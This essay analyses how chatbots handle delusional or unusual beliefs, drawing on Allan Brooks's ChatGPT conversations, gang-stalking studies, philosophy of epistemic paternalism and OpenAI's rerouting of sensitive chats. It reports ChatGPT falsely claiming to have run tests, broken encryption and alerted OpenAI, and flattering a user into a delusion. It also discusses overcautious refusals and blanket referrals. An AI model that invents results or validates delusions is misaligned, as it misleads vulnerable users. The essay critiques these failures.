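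These false claims did a different kind of harm from flattery, because a false test result gives a person a reason to believe an idea, not just a feeling that it is good. Anyone who accepted that the encryption had been broken could reasonably worry about banks. The false claim about a report to OpenAI could also have done harm, since a person who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Brooks wrote to OpenAI himself too, and eventually received a reply that seemed to come from a person.

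A chatbot should separate what it has done from what it expects. "I ran the program and it printed this number" reports an event, while "This program should find the key" is a prediction. "I have tested this" is false if no program ran. Where possible, the chatbot should also point to evidence outside the chat, such as a program the user can run on another computer or a confirmation email from the company. A chatbot's admissions of error need the same caution. After ChatGPT admitted to Brooks that the discovery was false, it produced documents with titles such as "gaslighting log" to explain how it had misled him. Those explanations came from the same system as the false test results, and Brooks had no better way of checking them.

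OpenAI could have measured some of this behaviour. Adler used automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public to analyse a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. The classifiers labelled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Users are sometimes right, so these percentages do not show how many replies were false. A company could still use repeated high scores as an easy signal that someone should review a conversation. Adler told Nolan that the signal existed but was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety process.

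### A second opinion

Brooks asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about his theory twice, and the answers left opposite impressions. According to Milton, Brooks's prompts were leading the first time. Gemini replied that if the theory were viable, his mind would be working on a level "almost unprecedented in human history". The "if" is easy to overlook, and the reply described how impressive the discovery would be without saying how likely it was.

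On 24 May he opened a new chat with Gemini and asked neutrally how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He copied each chatbot's messages to the other for about half an hour, until ChatGPT agreed with Gemini.

According to DT Next, Gemini answered well because it received the whole fantastical scenario in a first message, whereas ChatGPT had helped build it piece by piece. An experiment by the reporters supports this. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from Brooks's conversation and asked for the next reply. Both models continued much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Later models do better on similar tests, though not uniformly.

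But Gemini's first answer suggests that asking a different chatbot isn't enough if the question is leading. A chatbot that recommends a second opinion could also supply a neutral question, such as "Someone claims this method breaks standard encryption. What is the most likely mistake, and how would you test it?" *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* lists nudging users into new chats among Adler's recommendations. A new chat helps less if the product remembers earlier conversations, as ChatGPT did by default from early 2025. The user could then turn memory off or ask elsewhere.

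Asking a second chatbot also provides only a second opinion. Gemini happened to be right, but Brooks could not check its reasoning any better than ChatGPT's, and two models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake. With the ten-digit number, he would not have had to choose which chatbot to trust.

It is unclear whether Brooks was ever delusional in the clinical sense. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan read the chat but did not examine Brooks, and the therapist met him after he had stopped believing the claim. He gave up the belief after half an hour of good counterarguments, which suggests that it was not very fixed. He had asked for a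 reality check on the first night, and an honest answer then, followed by a real test, might well have saved him three weeks.

### When chatbots can do new mathematics

In May 2025, Brooks's claim to have made a major mathematical discovery with a chatbot was very unlikely to be true, because he had not finished high school and chatbots were not known for important mathematical discoveries. The second reason is much weaker now that language models have contributed to new mathematical results.

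An amateur with a strong enough model could now prove a new theorem, so a chatbot that dismissed such claims because the person lacked training would sometimes be wrong. Gemini told Brooks that it was "extremely, astronomically, fundamentally impossible" for ChatGPT to solve the cryptographic puzzles it claimed to have solved. That conclusion was sound for ChatGPT-4o and encryption, but it would be out of date as a general statement about language models and hard problems.

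Most such claims are probably still false. Better models produce more real discoveries, but they also make it easier to write something that only looks like one, and people who hear that AI is solving famous problems will wonder whether their own chatbot has solved one too. Nobody knows the ratio of genuine to false amateur results, so a chatbot has no good figure to quote.

The claims have become easier to check. If the user thinks he has a proof, a model can help him write it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He should run the checker himself, outside the chat, because a chatbot that invents a successful decryption could also invent a message that Lean accepted the proof. He will also need a mathematician to read the statement of the theorem. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, which may be trivial, well known or quite different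 from what he believes he has proved. For a theory like chronoarithmics, which never became exact enough to state a theorem, trying to write one down would be a useful test.

On 13 May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop and the discovery existed only within their conversation. ChatGPT answered that he was "deep in the woods of something real". A more cautious reply could also have been weak:

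> "I can't verify this, but it's a fascinating idea, and outsiders have made great discoveries before. You may want to consult an expert."

Every part of this is defensible, yet Brooks could have read it as encouragement. It also leaves him to find the expert and work out what to ask. A better reply would be:

> "Yes, that may be what has happened. I can't point to any test in which your method broke real encryption, and I shouldn't have said that it worked. You can find out without relying on me by asking someone who knows about computers to encrypt a random ten-digit number with standard software and keep the key. If your method finds the number, you have something important. I expect it won't, and then you shouldn't believe that it breaks encryption, whatever I've said. I think you should try this before warning anyone that encryption is broken. How much have you been sleeping?"

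This reply gives a probability and a test, and it withdraws the false claim that matters most. It could disappoint him badly, so the chatbot should keep showing interest in how he is after it asks about sleep. But 13 May was only a week after the first question about pi, and two days later he sent his warnings to the security agencies.

### The Martha Mitchell effect

When ChatGPT told Brooks that a security agency was probably watching him, he began checking for unfamiliar faces at his son's school and looking through his curtains before going out. He had no equivalent of the ten-digit number for this belief, because neither an empty street nor an unfamiliar parent at the school gate could show whether he was being watched.

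A person who says someone is watching them may be right. In 1972 Martha Mitchell was married to John Mitchell, the former attorney general who was running President Nixon's re-election campaign. After the Watergate break-in, she told reporters that the campaign was involved in dirty tricks, that a guard had held her in a California hotel, and that someone had sedated her by force. Nixon's allies said she drank and was mentally unstable. Investigators later exposed the dirty tricks, and in 1975 James McCord, one of the Watergate burglars, backed her story about the hotel. The psychologist Brendan Maher used the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for cases where a clinician mistakes a true but improbable claim for a delusion.

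Nixon's allies had a motive to discredit Martha Mitchell, but a clinician acting in good faith can also dismiss a true claim as a delusion, because it sounds unlikely and she cannot investigate it. Asking how the person holds the belief may not correct the error. A woman whose former partner really is following her may be terrified, think of little else and check the windows all night. She would score high on distress, preoccupation and disruption to daily life, and also on conviction, because she has seen him.

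A chatbot is in one respect more likely than a clinician to make this error, because it can't see the bruise on her arm or talk to the neighbour who saw him too. But it can avoid it by not diagnosing from the claim alone. The details of the claim are more informative, as a study of stalking complaints shows.

### One stalker or a whole network

Sheridan and James (2015), in *Complaints of group-stalking (‘gang-stalking’)*, collected anonymous online questionnaires from people who considered themselves victims of stalking. Of the 1,040 who met research definitions of stalking, 128 (12.3%) reported that an organised group was stalking them. The researchers compared them with 128 randomly chosen respondents who reported a single stalker. They judged all 128 complaints of group stalking likely to be delusional, compared with five (3.9%) of the complaints about a single stalker.

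If the other 912 respondents resembled the random sample, about 36 of them had a probable delusion and about 876 did not. Anyone who treated all complaints about a single stalker as delusions would wrongly dismiss about 24 people for every delusion they recognised.

The 100% figure is less certain than it looks. The questionnaires were anonymous, so the researchers could not investigate what had happened. *Haunted people syndrome revisited* (Lange, Houran and colleagues, 2020), which reanalysed the data with Sheridan as a co-author, gives some of the reasons for judging the complaints delusional. The complainants generally could not identify a leader or provide evidence of who was behind the stalking, whereas in an analysis of 175 stalking studies, 80% of victims knew their stalker. But victims of a careful group would also struggle to name its leader, so treating this as a sign of delusion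 partly assumes the result. Even if every judgement was right, finding that 128 out of 128 complaints were delusional is statistically compatible with roughly 2% of such complaints being genuine.

The word "group" is also too broad. Researchers count three or more people as a group, so a woman whose former husband and his two brothers take turns parking outside her house would qualify, though nothing about her account is strange. The typical complaint of gang stalking is very different. *Linguistic Analysis of Online Communication About a Novel Persecutory Belief System (Gangstalking)* describes people who believe that thousands of others are harassing them through acts that would be harmless on their own, such as clearing their throats or giving dirty looks in the street.

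*The Phenomenology of Group Stalking (‘Gang-Stalking’)* (Sheridan, James and Roth, 2020) analysed 50 accounts posted online. Of the writers, 94% reported being followed or physically watched, 80% reported a conspiracy by several agencies, and 40% reported mind control or another form of remote control. Twenty gave a reason for the stalking, and none of them blamed a named person. The accounts were found through internet searches and had to be at least 250 words long, so people with milder or more private suspicions are probably missing.

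The difference also shows in what people report. Lange and colleagues' scores allow for the number of experiences each person reported. On those scores, complainants of group stalking were readier to mention being followed or spied on, while people with one stalker were readier to mention unwanted texts and emails. Texts and emails leave a record that someone else can read. The chatbot can therefore ask questions whose answers help whoever is right:

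| Question | Suggests a real stalker | Suggests a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who is doing it? | A former partner, colleague or neighbour | Large numbers of strangers |
| What have they done? | Sent messages, visited, made threats | Coughed, glanced, driven past |
| Why? | A break-up or a quarrel | An experiment, or no known reason |
| What could another person see? | Texts, call logs, camera footage | Ordinary events that seem to carry a meaning |

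None of these answers settles whether the claim is a delusion. One in five victims in the older studies did not know their stalker, and a person with a delusion can accuse a named neighbour. Police officers and private investigators do sometimes follow people. The answers change the odds, as the signs in the earlier arithmetic did, and the chatbot should keep listening for answers that suggest the opposite.

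Complaints of stalking, and of stalking by a group, are both common enough to matter. Sheridan and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that 8% of women and 2% of men experience stalking at some point. They suggest that about 0.66% of women and 0.17% of men in Western countries may at some point feel that a group is stalking them. Their inputs would give higher figures, nearly 1% and 0.24%, and both estimates assume that people who answer surveys about stalking are typical. The Stalking Risk Profile's page *Great article on 'gang stalking' in the New York Times* estimates that possibly a quarter of the queries its specialists receive through their website come from people who are clearly unwell and believe that an organised group is stalking them.

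### What each mistake does

If a chatbot treats a real stalking victim as paranoid, she may doubt herself and stop keeping the messages that a court would need. She may also expect the police to react the same way and not call them, even though the stalker still knows where she is.

When a chatbot confirms a delusion of persecution, it tells a frightened person that their enemies are real. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a chatbot that agreed with a user that the government was watching him and his neighbours were spying on him. Landymore mentions a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT had supported his belief that she was part of a conspiracy against him. Of the 50 accounts of gang stalking, 32% included a determination to fight back and 16% included hatred or violent tendencies. Sheridan and colleagues consider serious violence rare in this group, but they cite a study of four men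 who believed they were victims of gang stalking and together killed 28 people.

In the 2015 comparison, people who complained of group stalking had more symptoms of depression and trauma than people with one stalker, and more trouble at work and in their social lives. A chatbot should not offer them less help because it doubts their explanation.

### Two complaints and four replies

Suppose a woman writes, "My ex keeps turning up wherever I go. I think he's tracking my phone." A weak reply would be:

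> "That sounds stressful. When we're anxious, coincidences can start to look like patterns. Have you thought about talking to a therapist?"

The sentence about coincidences resembles the one in OpenAI's approved reply to the calm man with the newscasters. There it was gentle and probably true. Here it is likely to be wrong, and it could persuade her to ignore a danger. A better reply would be:

> "That could well be happening. People do track former partners, through a shared account, an app, or a tag hidden in a bag or a car. I can't check your phone, and he may be finding out some other way, perhaps through a friend. If he might have access to this phone, use one he has never touched to contact a stalking or domestic abuse service. Ask them before you remove anything, because he may notice. Keep his messages, and write down when and where he appears. Are you safe right now? If you're in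 danger, call the emergency services."

This follows the checking procedure without making her prove anything first. It leaves open whether the tracker exists, and the advice would still help if a mutual friend were telling him where she was.

Now suppose a man writes, "Different cars follow me every day. Strangers cough when I walk past so that I know they're watching." A weak reply would be:

> "That sounds like a coordinated effort to intimidate you. Start a log of the number plates and note every time someone coughs."

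The first sentence confirms the delusion and the second gives him a way to add to it. A log is good advice for the woman because her former partner is one man and his visits are fairly distinct events. On a busy street the man could fill a notebook in an afternoon, and every entry would look to him like more evidence. A better reply would be:

> "That sounds exhausting and frightening. I don't believe strangers are coughing to send you a message. People cough all the time, and organising so many of them would be almost impossible. I can't see your street, though, so if a particular person has threatened you or keeps coming to your home, I'd like to hear about it. How have you been sleeping? A doctor could help with the fear and the lack of sleep, whatever is causing them. Is there someone you trust who could be with you today?"

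The chatbot should take care in how it brings up the doctor, because many people in his position believe the whole purpose of the harassment is to make them look mentally ill, and some of the 50 writers counted doctors among the conspirators. Suggesting that a doctor could help with his sleep gives him a reason to go without first giving up his belief. If he asks whether the chatbot thinks he is ill, it should say that experiences like his can be a symptom of a treatable illness and that a doctor could find out whether his are. Avoiding the question would confirm his suspicion that people are hiding something from him.

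He may want to test his claim, as Brooks did. One limited check can be reasonable, such as having a mechanic look for a tracker, as long as he says beforehand what he would conclude if the mechanic found nothing. If he answers that the mechanic would be in on it, a second mechanic won't help, and the chatbot should stop suggesting checks and go back to asking about his sleep and who could be with him. If he talks about confronting a driver or buying a weapon, the chatbot should urge him to stay away from the people he suspects and call a crisis line or the emergency services.

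## When does caution become epistemic paternalism?

The man who thinks strangers cough to send him messages never asked whether he was right, about his sleep, or whether he should see a doctor, but the better reply addressed all three. He could object that the chatbot was managing his beliefs instead of answering him. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how a person forms beliefs, without consulting them, in order to make those beliefs truer.

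Alvin Goldman started the modern debate in 1991. *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* (2025) quotes a norm he discussed. Under this norm, from a purely epistemic point of view, anyone who controls the evidence on a question should share all of it with whoever has to answer it, if doing so is little burden. Judges break this norm when they keep a defendant's past crimes from a jury. Jurors may read too much into a criminal record, so hiding it can bring them closer to the truth.

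Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij gave a fuller definition in 2013. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, sets out its three conditions:

1. **Interference.** An act or omission limits someone's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
2. **No consultation.** Whoever interferes does not ask the person about it first.
3. **Improvement.** The purpose is to make the person epistemically better off, for example by giving them truer beliefs.

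The third condition concerns the act's purpose, so a failed attempt still counts as epistemic paternalism. An act can also count even if the person doesn't object, and a jury might well be glad of the judge's help. An act that meets all three conditions isn't necessarily wrong, but it needs a justification.

Jackson (2021), in *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, would replace consultation with consent, because someone who asks, hears "no" and goes ahead anyway is still being paternalistic. Croce reads the second condition as already covering this case. Jackson also suggests that the interference must be intentional and significant. A neighbour who shares too much about his day is not really being paternalistic. Handing someone a pamphlet is nearly as harmless, presenting only some of the facts is more serious, and lying and threats are worse still.

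### Eight things a chatbot can do

Jackson points out that if epistemic paternalism requires acting only for the sake of someone's beliefs, it hardly ever happens. Even the judge mainly wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. But if mixed motives count, the category becomes much larger and harder to tell apart from ordinary paternalism. The table includes cases with mixed motives, as long as improving the user's beliefs is a substantial part of the purpose. It assumes that the chatbot has not asked the user first.

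| Action | Interference with inquiry | Usual purpose | Epistemic paternalism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding agreement | None, unless the chatbot hides evidence | Honesty | Rarely |
| Stating disagreement | Slight, and none if the user asked | Truer beliefs | Only if the user did not want to know |
| Asking questions | Slight, unless they steer the user covertly | Safety or truer beliefs | Sometimes |
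| Suggesting help unasked | Slight, more if repeated | Health | Rarely |
| Refusing the topic | Considerable, but open | Mixed | Often |
| Silently switching models | Considerable and hidden | Mixed | Usually |
| Ending the chat | Complete within that chat, but open | Mixed | Often |
| Alerting another person | Mostly indirect | Safety | Rarely |

Alerting another person is the most drastic action in the table, but it is seldom *epistemic* paternalism. A company that contacts a user's mother to keep him safe, whatever he believes, is being paternalistic in the ordinary sense. If it contacts the police to protect somebody else, it is not acting paternalistically at all. The term is therefore a poor guide to how badly an action could hurt the user, who might lose far more from a police visit than from a covert attempt to correct his beliefs.

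Whether the user can see the interference also matters. Ending a chat is blunter than switching models, but the user knows it has happened and can complain or go elsewhere. If the model changes without notice, they may not know there is anything to complain about.

A question can be paternalistic in one setting and not in another. A therapist who asks a patient to count how often a newsreader matches his thoughts hopes to weaken the patient's belief, but the patient has agreed to therapy. OpenAI's approved reply to the calm man with the newscasters contains a similar question, and he has not agreed to therapy. The interference is still small, because he can see where the question leads and ignore it. The chatbot could avoid even that interference by first asking, "Would you like to know what I think?" It could usually accept a "no". But if he then says he is about to confront a newsreader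 at her home, it should tell him what it thinks anyway, even though that would be paternalistic.

### Is declining to agree ever paternalistic?

A chatbot does not seem paternalistic when it declines to agree that newscasters read thoughts. The user is still free to believe it and to look for evidence, and the chatbot isn't hiding any evidence for the claim, because it has none.

But suppose the man who suspects a tracker in his car asks the chatbot to search for anything relevant, and it finds a news story reporting that his employer put trackers in workers' cars last year. The chatbot estimates that he is unwell, replies that it can't confirm his suspicion, and leaves out the story so that he won't jump to conclusions. It has treated him as the judge treats the jury, and its reply meets all three of Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions, even though it seems only to decline to agree. A chatbot would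 do the same to an amateur mathematician if it found no error in his proof but didn't tell him so, to avoid making him grandiose.

Withholding agreement is harmless only when the chatbot has no good grounds for agreeing. Goldman's norm also counts against vague replies such as Girgis's "hard to confirm", because they withhold information the chatbot has.

Giving people information can be paternalistic too. Jackson mentions patients who have asked not to know about their medical condition. The bereaved daughter asked for a list of Catholic prayers, not an opinion on heaven, and a chatbot that volunteered one to improve her beliefs would be interfering, if only slightly.

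### Credibility and a psychiatric history

Too much caution can also wrong someone by treating them as unreliable about their own life. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this epistemic injustice. In her example, a white police officer asks a Black driver whether the car is his. The driver truthfully says yes, but the officer doesn't believe him because of prejudice.

Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017) argue in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* that psychiatric patients are especially exposed to such injustice. As a medical student in Munich, Crichton saw a young man on an acute ward who said he was related to the Soviet leader of the day. The consultant took this as a grandiose delusion and evidence of psychosis, but it was true. In another case, doctors detained a former nun after a worker at her house reported smoke damage from the incense she had burned for years to drive away evil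 spirits. A tribunal found that her beliefs fitted her faith and that she showed no sign of psychosis, and ended her detention.

Crichton and colleagues also describe a trap for patients who know the psychiatric system. These patients may hide their symptoms because they fear a diagnosis or forced treatment. If they disclose the symptoms anyway, a psychiatrist may conclude that the illness must be severe, since they could not hide them.

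Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, reply that a few cases are weak evidence about ordinary practice. In their view, the nun's doctors did their job badly, which existing standards already condemn. They also argue that a diagnosis differs from the driver's race, because a psychotic illness can affect what a person believes, while race has no bearing on whether someone knows who owns a car. Sometimes a doctor ought to be sceptical, as when a patient denies a recent suicide attempt but his blood test and injuries suggest one. Spencer, Kidd and Harris (2023) answer that epistemic injustice should still matter to psychiatrists.

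Kious and colleagues are probably right that a diagnosis is evidence, but their best defence of psychiatrists works badly for chatbots. They write that if a patient says he is Elon Musk's adult son, the staff will doubt him at first, then phone relatives, read his records and call his earlier doctors. By then they will probably know whether he is telling the truth. A chatbot can make the same initial error, but it has almost none of these ways to correct it and no blood test to justify its doubt.

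A woman might tell a chatbot, "I have schizophrenia, and my landlord lets himself into my flat." Her diagnosis makes a delusion more likely, but the landlord is no less likely to have a key. A camera and a tenants' advice service would help her as much as they would help anyone else. If the chatbot drops that advice and only suggests contacting her care team, she loses useful help because she disclosed her diagnosis. She may leave it out next time, and then the chatbot won't know about it if she decides to stop her medication.

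A product with memory of earlier chats could prolong the disadvantage for years. OpenAI says it uses its safety summaries only for serious safety concerns and does not intend them as general personalisation or long-term memory. A company that extended such notes to psychosis would need similar limits, and letting users read and correct the notes would be fairer still.

### One rule for a billion users

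Members of small religions could face the nun's problem more often than other people. A model that judges claims by how strange they sound will tend to rate familiar practices as less alarming, so it may rate someone who burns incense against spirits as less well than someone who says grace. This is an inference, not a measured result, but a company could easily miss the problem if it looked only at averages. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 1% of healthy users from a religious minority each week and 0.1% of other healthy users. If the minority makes up 1% of all users, the overall false alarm rate is only about 0.11%, even though the detector wrongly flags the minority's healthy members ten times as often.

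If a chatbot with a billion weekly users wrongly flagged even 0.1% of them, it would affect about a million people a week. A psychiatrist's mistake affects her own patients, and another psychiatrist or a tribunal may overrule her. A company's rule applies to every user in every country, including places where hearing from a dead relative is an ordinary part of mourning. Flagged users have no tribunal to appeal to, but the company can correct a bad rule everywhere with a single update, which no health service can do.

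The simplest cautious rule is to recommend professional help every time. Anthropic's constitution uses nearly this rule as an example of how training can go wrong. If Claude were trained to always recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when that didn't serve the person, it might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the user's needs. Anthropic worries that this trait would then spread to other situations, because it currently believes that even narrow training can change a model's broader character.

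The passage reports no experiment with this rule, so the danger is a hypothesis, but it is still a good reason to explain to a model why and when a referral helps. Anthropic also accepts that fixed rules suit some cases, particularly where errors are so serious that predictable behaviour matters most. A fixed rule would suit a user with a plan to kill himself, but not someone who felt a presence after a funeral.

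### What would justify interfering?

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks epistemic paternalism is justified if it meets two conditions. The burden-of-proof condition is that whoever interferes must be able to show from the available evidence that everyone affected is very likely to benefit, compared with the alternatives. The alignment condition is that other reasons, such as health or fairness, must either support the interference or have no bearing on it.

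The first condition is very demanding. With the hypothetical detector from earlier, about 6% of flagged users were ill. If a company stopped talking to everyone it flagged, about 94 in every 100 of them would lose something and gain nothing. Even a question about sleep fails on a strict reading, because a healthy user gains nothing from it. It passes only if we may weigh a small burden on many people against a large benefit to a few, as the cost threshold does. A policy of never endorsing claims without good grounds does much better, because a healthy amateur who has made a mistake in his proof also benefits from hearing about it.

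Croce adds that strong reasons concerning a particular person can justify interfering even without statistics. The woman who writes that God has healed her and that she is stopping her lithium tonight has given such reasons herself. The second condition, alignment, also holds, because concern for her health and concern for the truth both favour warning her. These concerns conflict for the bereaved daughter, since an unrequested lecture on heaven might inform her but would be unkind. Ahlstrom-Vij admits that alignment is not always necessary, because strong epistemic reasons may outweigh a weak reason against interfering.

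Goldman held that interference is justified only if there is reason to think the person interfering is an expert. Croce doubts that expertise is enough. He imagines a brilliant mathematician who advises a young colleague to work through a solved problem from scratch, then forgets her advice and tells him the answer a week later. She knows the subject but misjudges what he needs. A chatbot may have more psychiatric information than its user and make the same kind of mistake, for example by explaining delusions at length to someone who needs sleep.

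The case for caution is strong largely because of what happens when a chatbot misses an illness. In *Fatal deception*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) summarises seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in California in late 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide. The other three, brought by Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, concern delusional beliefs. Madden, 32, alleges that ChatGPT posed as divine entities, encouraged her to leave her job and advised her to turn away police who came to check on her. She later received involuntary psychiatric care. Irwin, 30, alleges that ChatGPT praised his theory of faster-than-light travel, and he spent 63 days in hospital. No court had ruled on these allegations when Bélisle-Pipon wrote.

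If the claims are accurate, the most obvious failures in Madden's and Irwin's cases were false statements and unearned praise. A chatbot could have avoided both without refusing a topic or alerting anyone. Bélisle-Pipon wants much more, including compulsory breaks after very heavy use and automatic refusals for self-harm and violence. He points out that chatbots already refuse to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, so firm limits are technically possible. That comparison works for requests about suicide methods, which a model can often recognise from the wording. It works less well for delusions, because a healthy person can type the same sentence as someone who is ill.

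A time limit avoids this problem because it doesn't require judging anyone's beliefs. Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day for three weeks, so almost any limit would have interrupted him. But it would also interrupt a housebound user who has nobody else to talk to, and a determined user could switch to another chatbot.

Alerting other people is harder to judge. Bélisle-Pipon cites reports that, months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had banned the suspect's account because of violent ideation. OpenAI had not told the police, citing its internal thresholds and a concern about "over-enforcement". It had to decide without the hindsight that makes a call to the police look plainly right, and the case alone cannot show how many other banned users wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

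Another argument for caution is that no reply is neutral. Jackson discusses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to choose the better option. A school cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well be the healthy food. A chatbot likewise has to say something to the man with the newscasters, and agreement would influence him at least as much as doubt. Even the order of its explanations may affect which one a user believes. If it mentions coincidence to a frightened woman before tracking apps, she may never check her phone.

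This argument is sound but limited. A chatbot must give some reply, so the argument supports choosing honest, useful replies over flattering ones. It doesn't support interventions that OpenAI could leave out, such as changing the model without telling the man.

### OpenAI's silent switch

OpenAI did something close to that on 2 September 2025, when *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to the passage Reece (2025) quotes, this would happen when, for example, the system detected signs of acute distress, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reece, a blogger, welcomed the change and wished it had come sooner.

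By the end of the month, the stated scope was wider. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Switching would be temporary and happen message by message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder noted that the change became obvious only to users who asked.

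TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* described many paying customers as furious at losing the model they had chosen. *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, said that the screen still showed GPT-4o while GPT-5 was answering, and told the company not to override "my autonomy". Another customer, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, asked for a way to opt out but also suspected a bug.

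The switch had a serious purpose, since GPT-4o was the model in many of the worst cases, but it also nearly meets the definition of epistemic paternalism. OpenAI interfered with users' choice without consulting them in the conversation. The purpose of the switch was probably mixed, but by October OpenAI was describing the rerouting alongside efforts to stop ChatGPT affirming ungrounded beliefs. OpenAI announced the switch publicly, which is better than secrecy, but few people who are upset late at night will have read a company blog.

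A short notice on the screen would have removed much of the objection. A silent switch is a particularly bad idea for a person who believes that hidden forces are tampering with his messages, because he could discover that a company really had changed which model was answering. OpenAI could argue that telling him the system had flagged his message would frighten or insult him, but a notice saying "A different model is answering because this topic seems sensitive" would give him less to be suspicious of.

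The complaints don't show how often the system misjudged healthy people. Angry customers are more likely to post than satisfied ones, and someone whose delusion GPT-4o had encouraged might protest in the same words as a novelist who liked its style. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 92% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version, but it gave no matching figure for conversations in which the user was well. The 2026 studies of chatbots and delusions don't provide one either, because they lack benign controls. Without a good measurement, nobody can say whether current models are too cautious with unusual beliefs.

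### Pressure from courts and attorneys general

Legal pressure mostly pushes companies towards more caution. None of the seven lawsuits against OpenAI is about ChatGPT treating a healthy person as ill. Courts will hear mainly about chatbots that were not cautious enough, because a family whose son has died can bring a large claim, while someone whose chatbot needlessly questioned his sanity has little to sue for.

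State officials added to the pressure on 9 December 2025, when 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies*. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains that the officials consider such outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users. They argued that state laws already require companies to warn users of risks and to avoid marketing defective products. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reports that the letter raised the possibility of civil and criminal prosecution.

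In the copy published by the Iowa Attorney General, the letter defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including outputs that make the software seem human. The definition applies to the chatbot's text, not the user's state of mind, so a wrong train time would count as delusional. The letter's description of sycophancy includes "validating doubts". Telling a woman that her former partner may well be tracking her phone validates a doubt, but it could also save her life. The letter concerns validation that developers did not intend, but a cautious company might not rely on that distinction.

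The pressure could still do good if it leads companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be spirits or to have run tests that they never ran. That is the easiest way to reduce false statements, and users lose nothing by it. But companies could also respond by adding a disclaimer and a hotline number to every conversation about God or grief. If a company did this only to protect itself in court, it would not count as paternalism but as something worse, because a paternalist at least has to consider whether the user will benefit.

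## Does reinforcing a delusion misread what the user wants?

Whether an honest chatbot is paternalistic toward a deluded user, overriding what he wants for his own good, depends on what he wants. Suppose a man writes, "The newscasters answer my thoughts. Am I right?" If he wants to know whether it is true, then "No, I don't think they can" gives him what he asked for, and a chatbot that agrees with him has failed at its task. If he wants somebody to agree with him, then flattering him is a correct reading of his request, and answering honestly means refusing it.

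A model that reinforces a delusion may have misinterpreted the user's request, or it may have interpreted the request correctly and given the user something harmful. Developers need to know which happened, because making the model better at interpreting requests would help only in the first case.

### Five ways to read a request

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could follow. The table applies five of them to the man with the newscasters.

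| Level | What the system follows | Its reply to "Am I right?" | A problem Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal words | Yes or no | King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by the words | Depends on whether he is asking or pleading | People can intend irrational or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Agreement, if he stays longer when the chatbot agrees | People often choose what harms them |
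| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | Probably the truth | Somebody has to correct his actual preferences |
| Interests | What is objectively good for him | Whatever helps him sleep, stay safe and keep his friends | His interests can conflict with other people's claims |

Gabriel's sixth level is values, meaning what the system morally ought to do. He favours it mainly because the other five don't settle conflicts between people. Those conflicts matter less when one man asks about his own belief.

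Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly distinguishes a user's "immediate desires", which are what he wants from the exchange, from his "final goals", which are the reasons behind the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out any other bugs it finds. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the user's long-term wellbeing, and his reliance on Claude is acceptable only if he would endorse it on reflection.

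A user's immediate wishes are what he wants from the next reply, and his reflective interests are what he would want if he were informed and thought about it calmly. Despite the name, reflective interests are closer to Gabriel's fourth level than to his fifth, because they are still the person's own wishes rather than someone else's idea of what is good for him.

### "Am I right?" as a real question

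One view is that a chatbot misreads the request when it flatters the user, because people who ask a question usually want the answer. Allan Brooks kept asking ChatGPT for reality checks, which suggests he wanted more than praise.

A person who hopes a chatbot will say "yes" often also wants the agreement to be sincere. The "yes" comforts him because he takes it as an honest opinion, and most of that comfort would disappear if he found out that the chatbot would have said the same to almost anybody. A chatbot that agrees automatically cannot give him the sincere agreement he wants.

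But people sometimes ask a question wanting only one answer, like a bride asking at the church door whether she looks all right. A man who is completely certain about the newscasters may be asking for company or to find out whose side the chatbot is on, rather than to settle a doubt. The view that reinforcing a delusion misreads what the user wants therefore fits people who are still unsure, such as many in the early stages of an illness, better than people who are fully convinced.

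### What users reward

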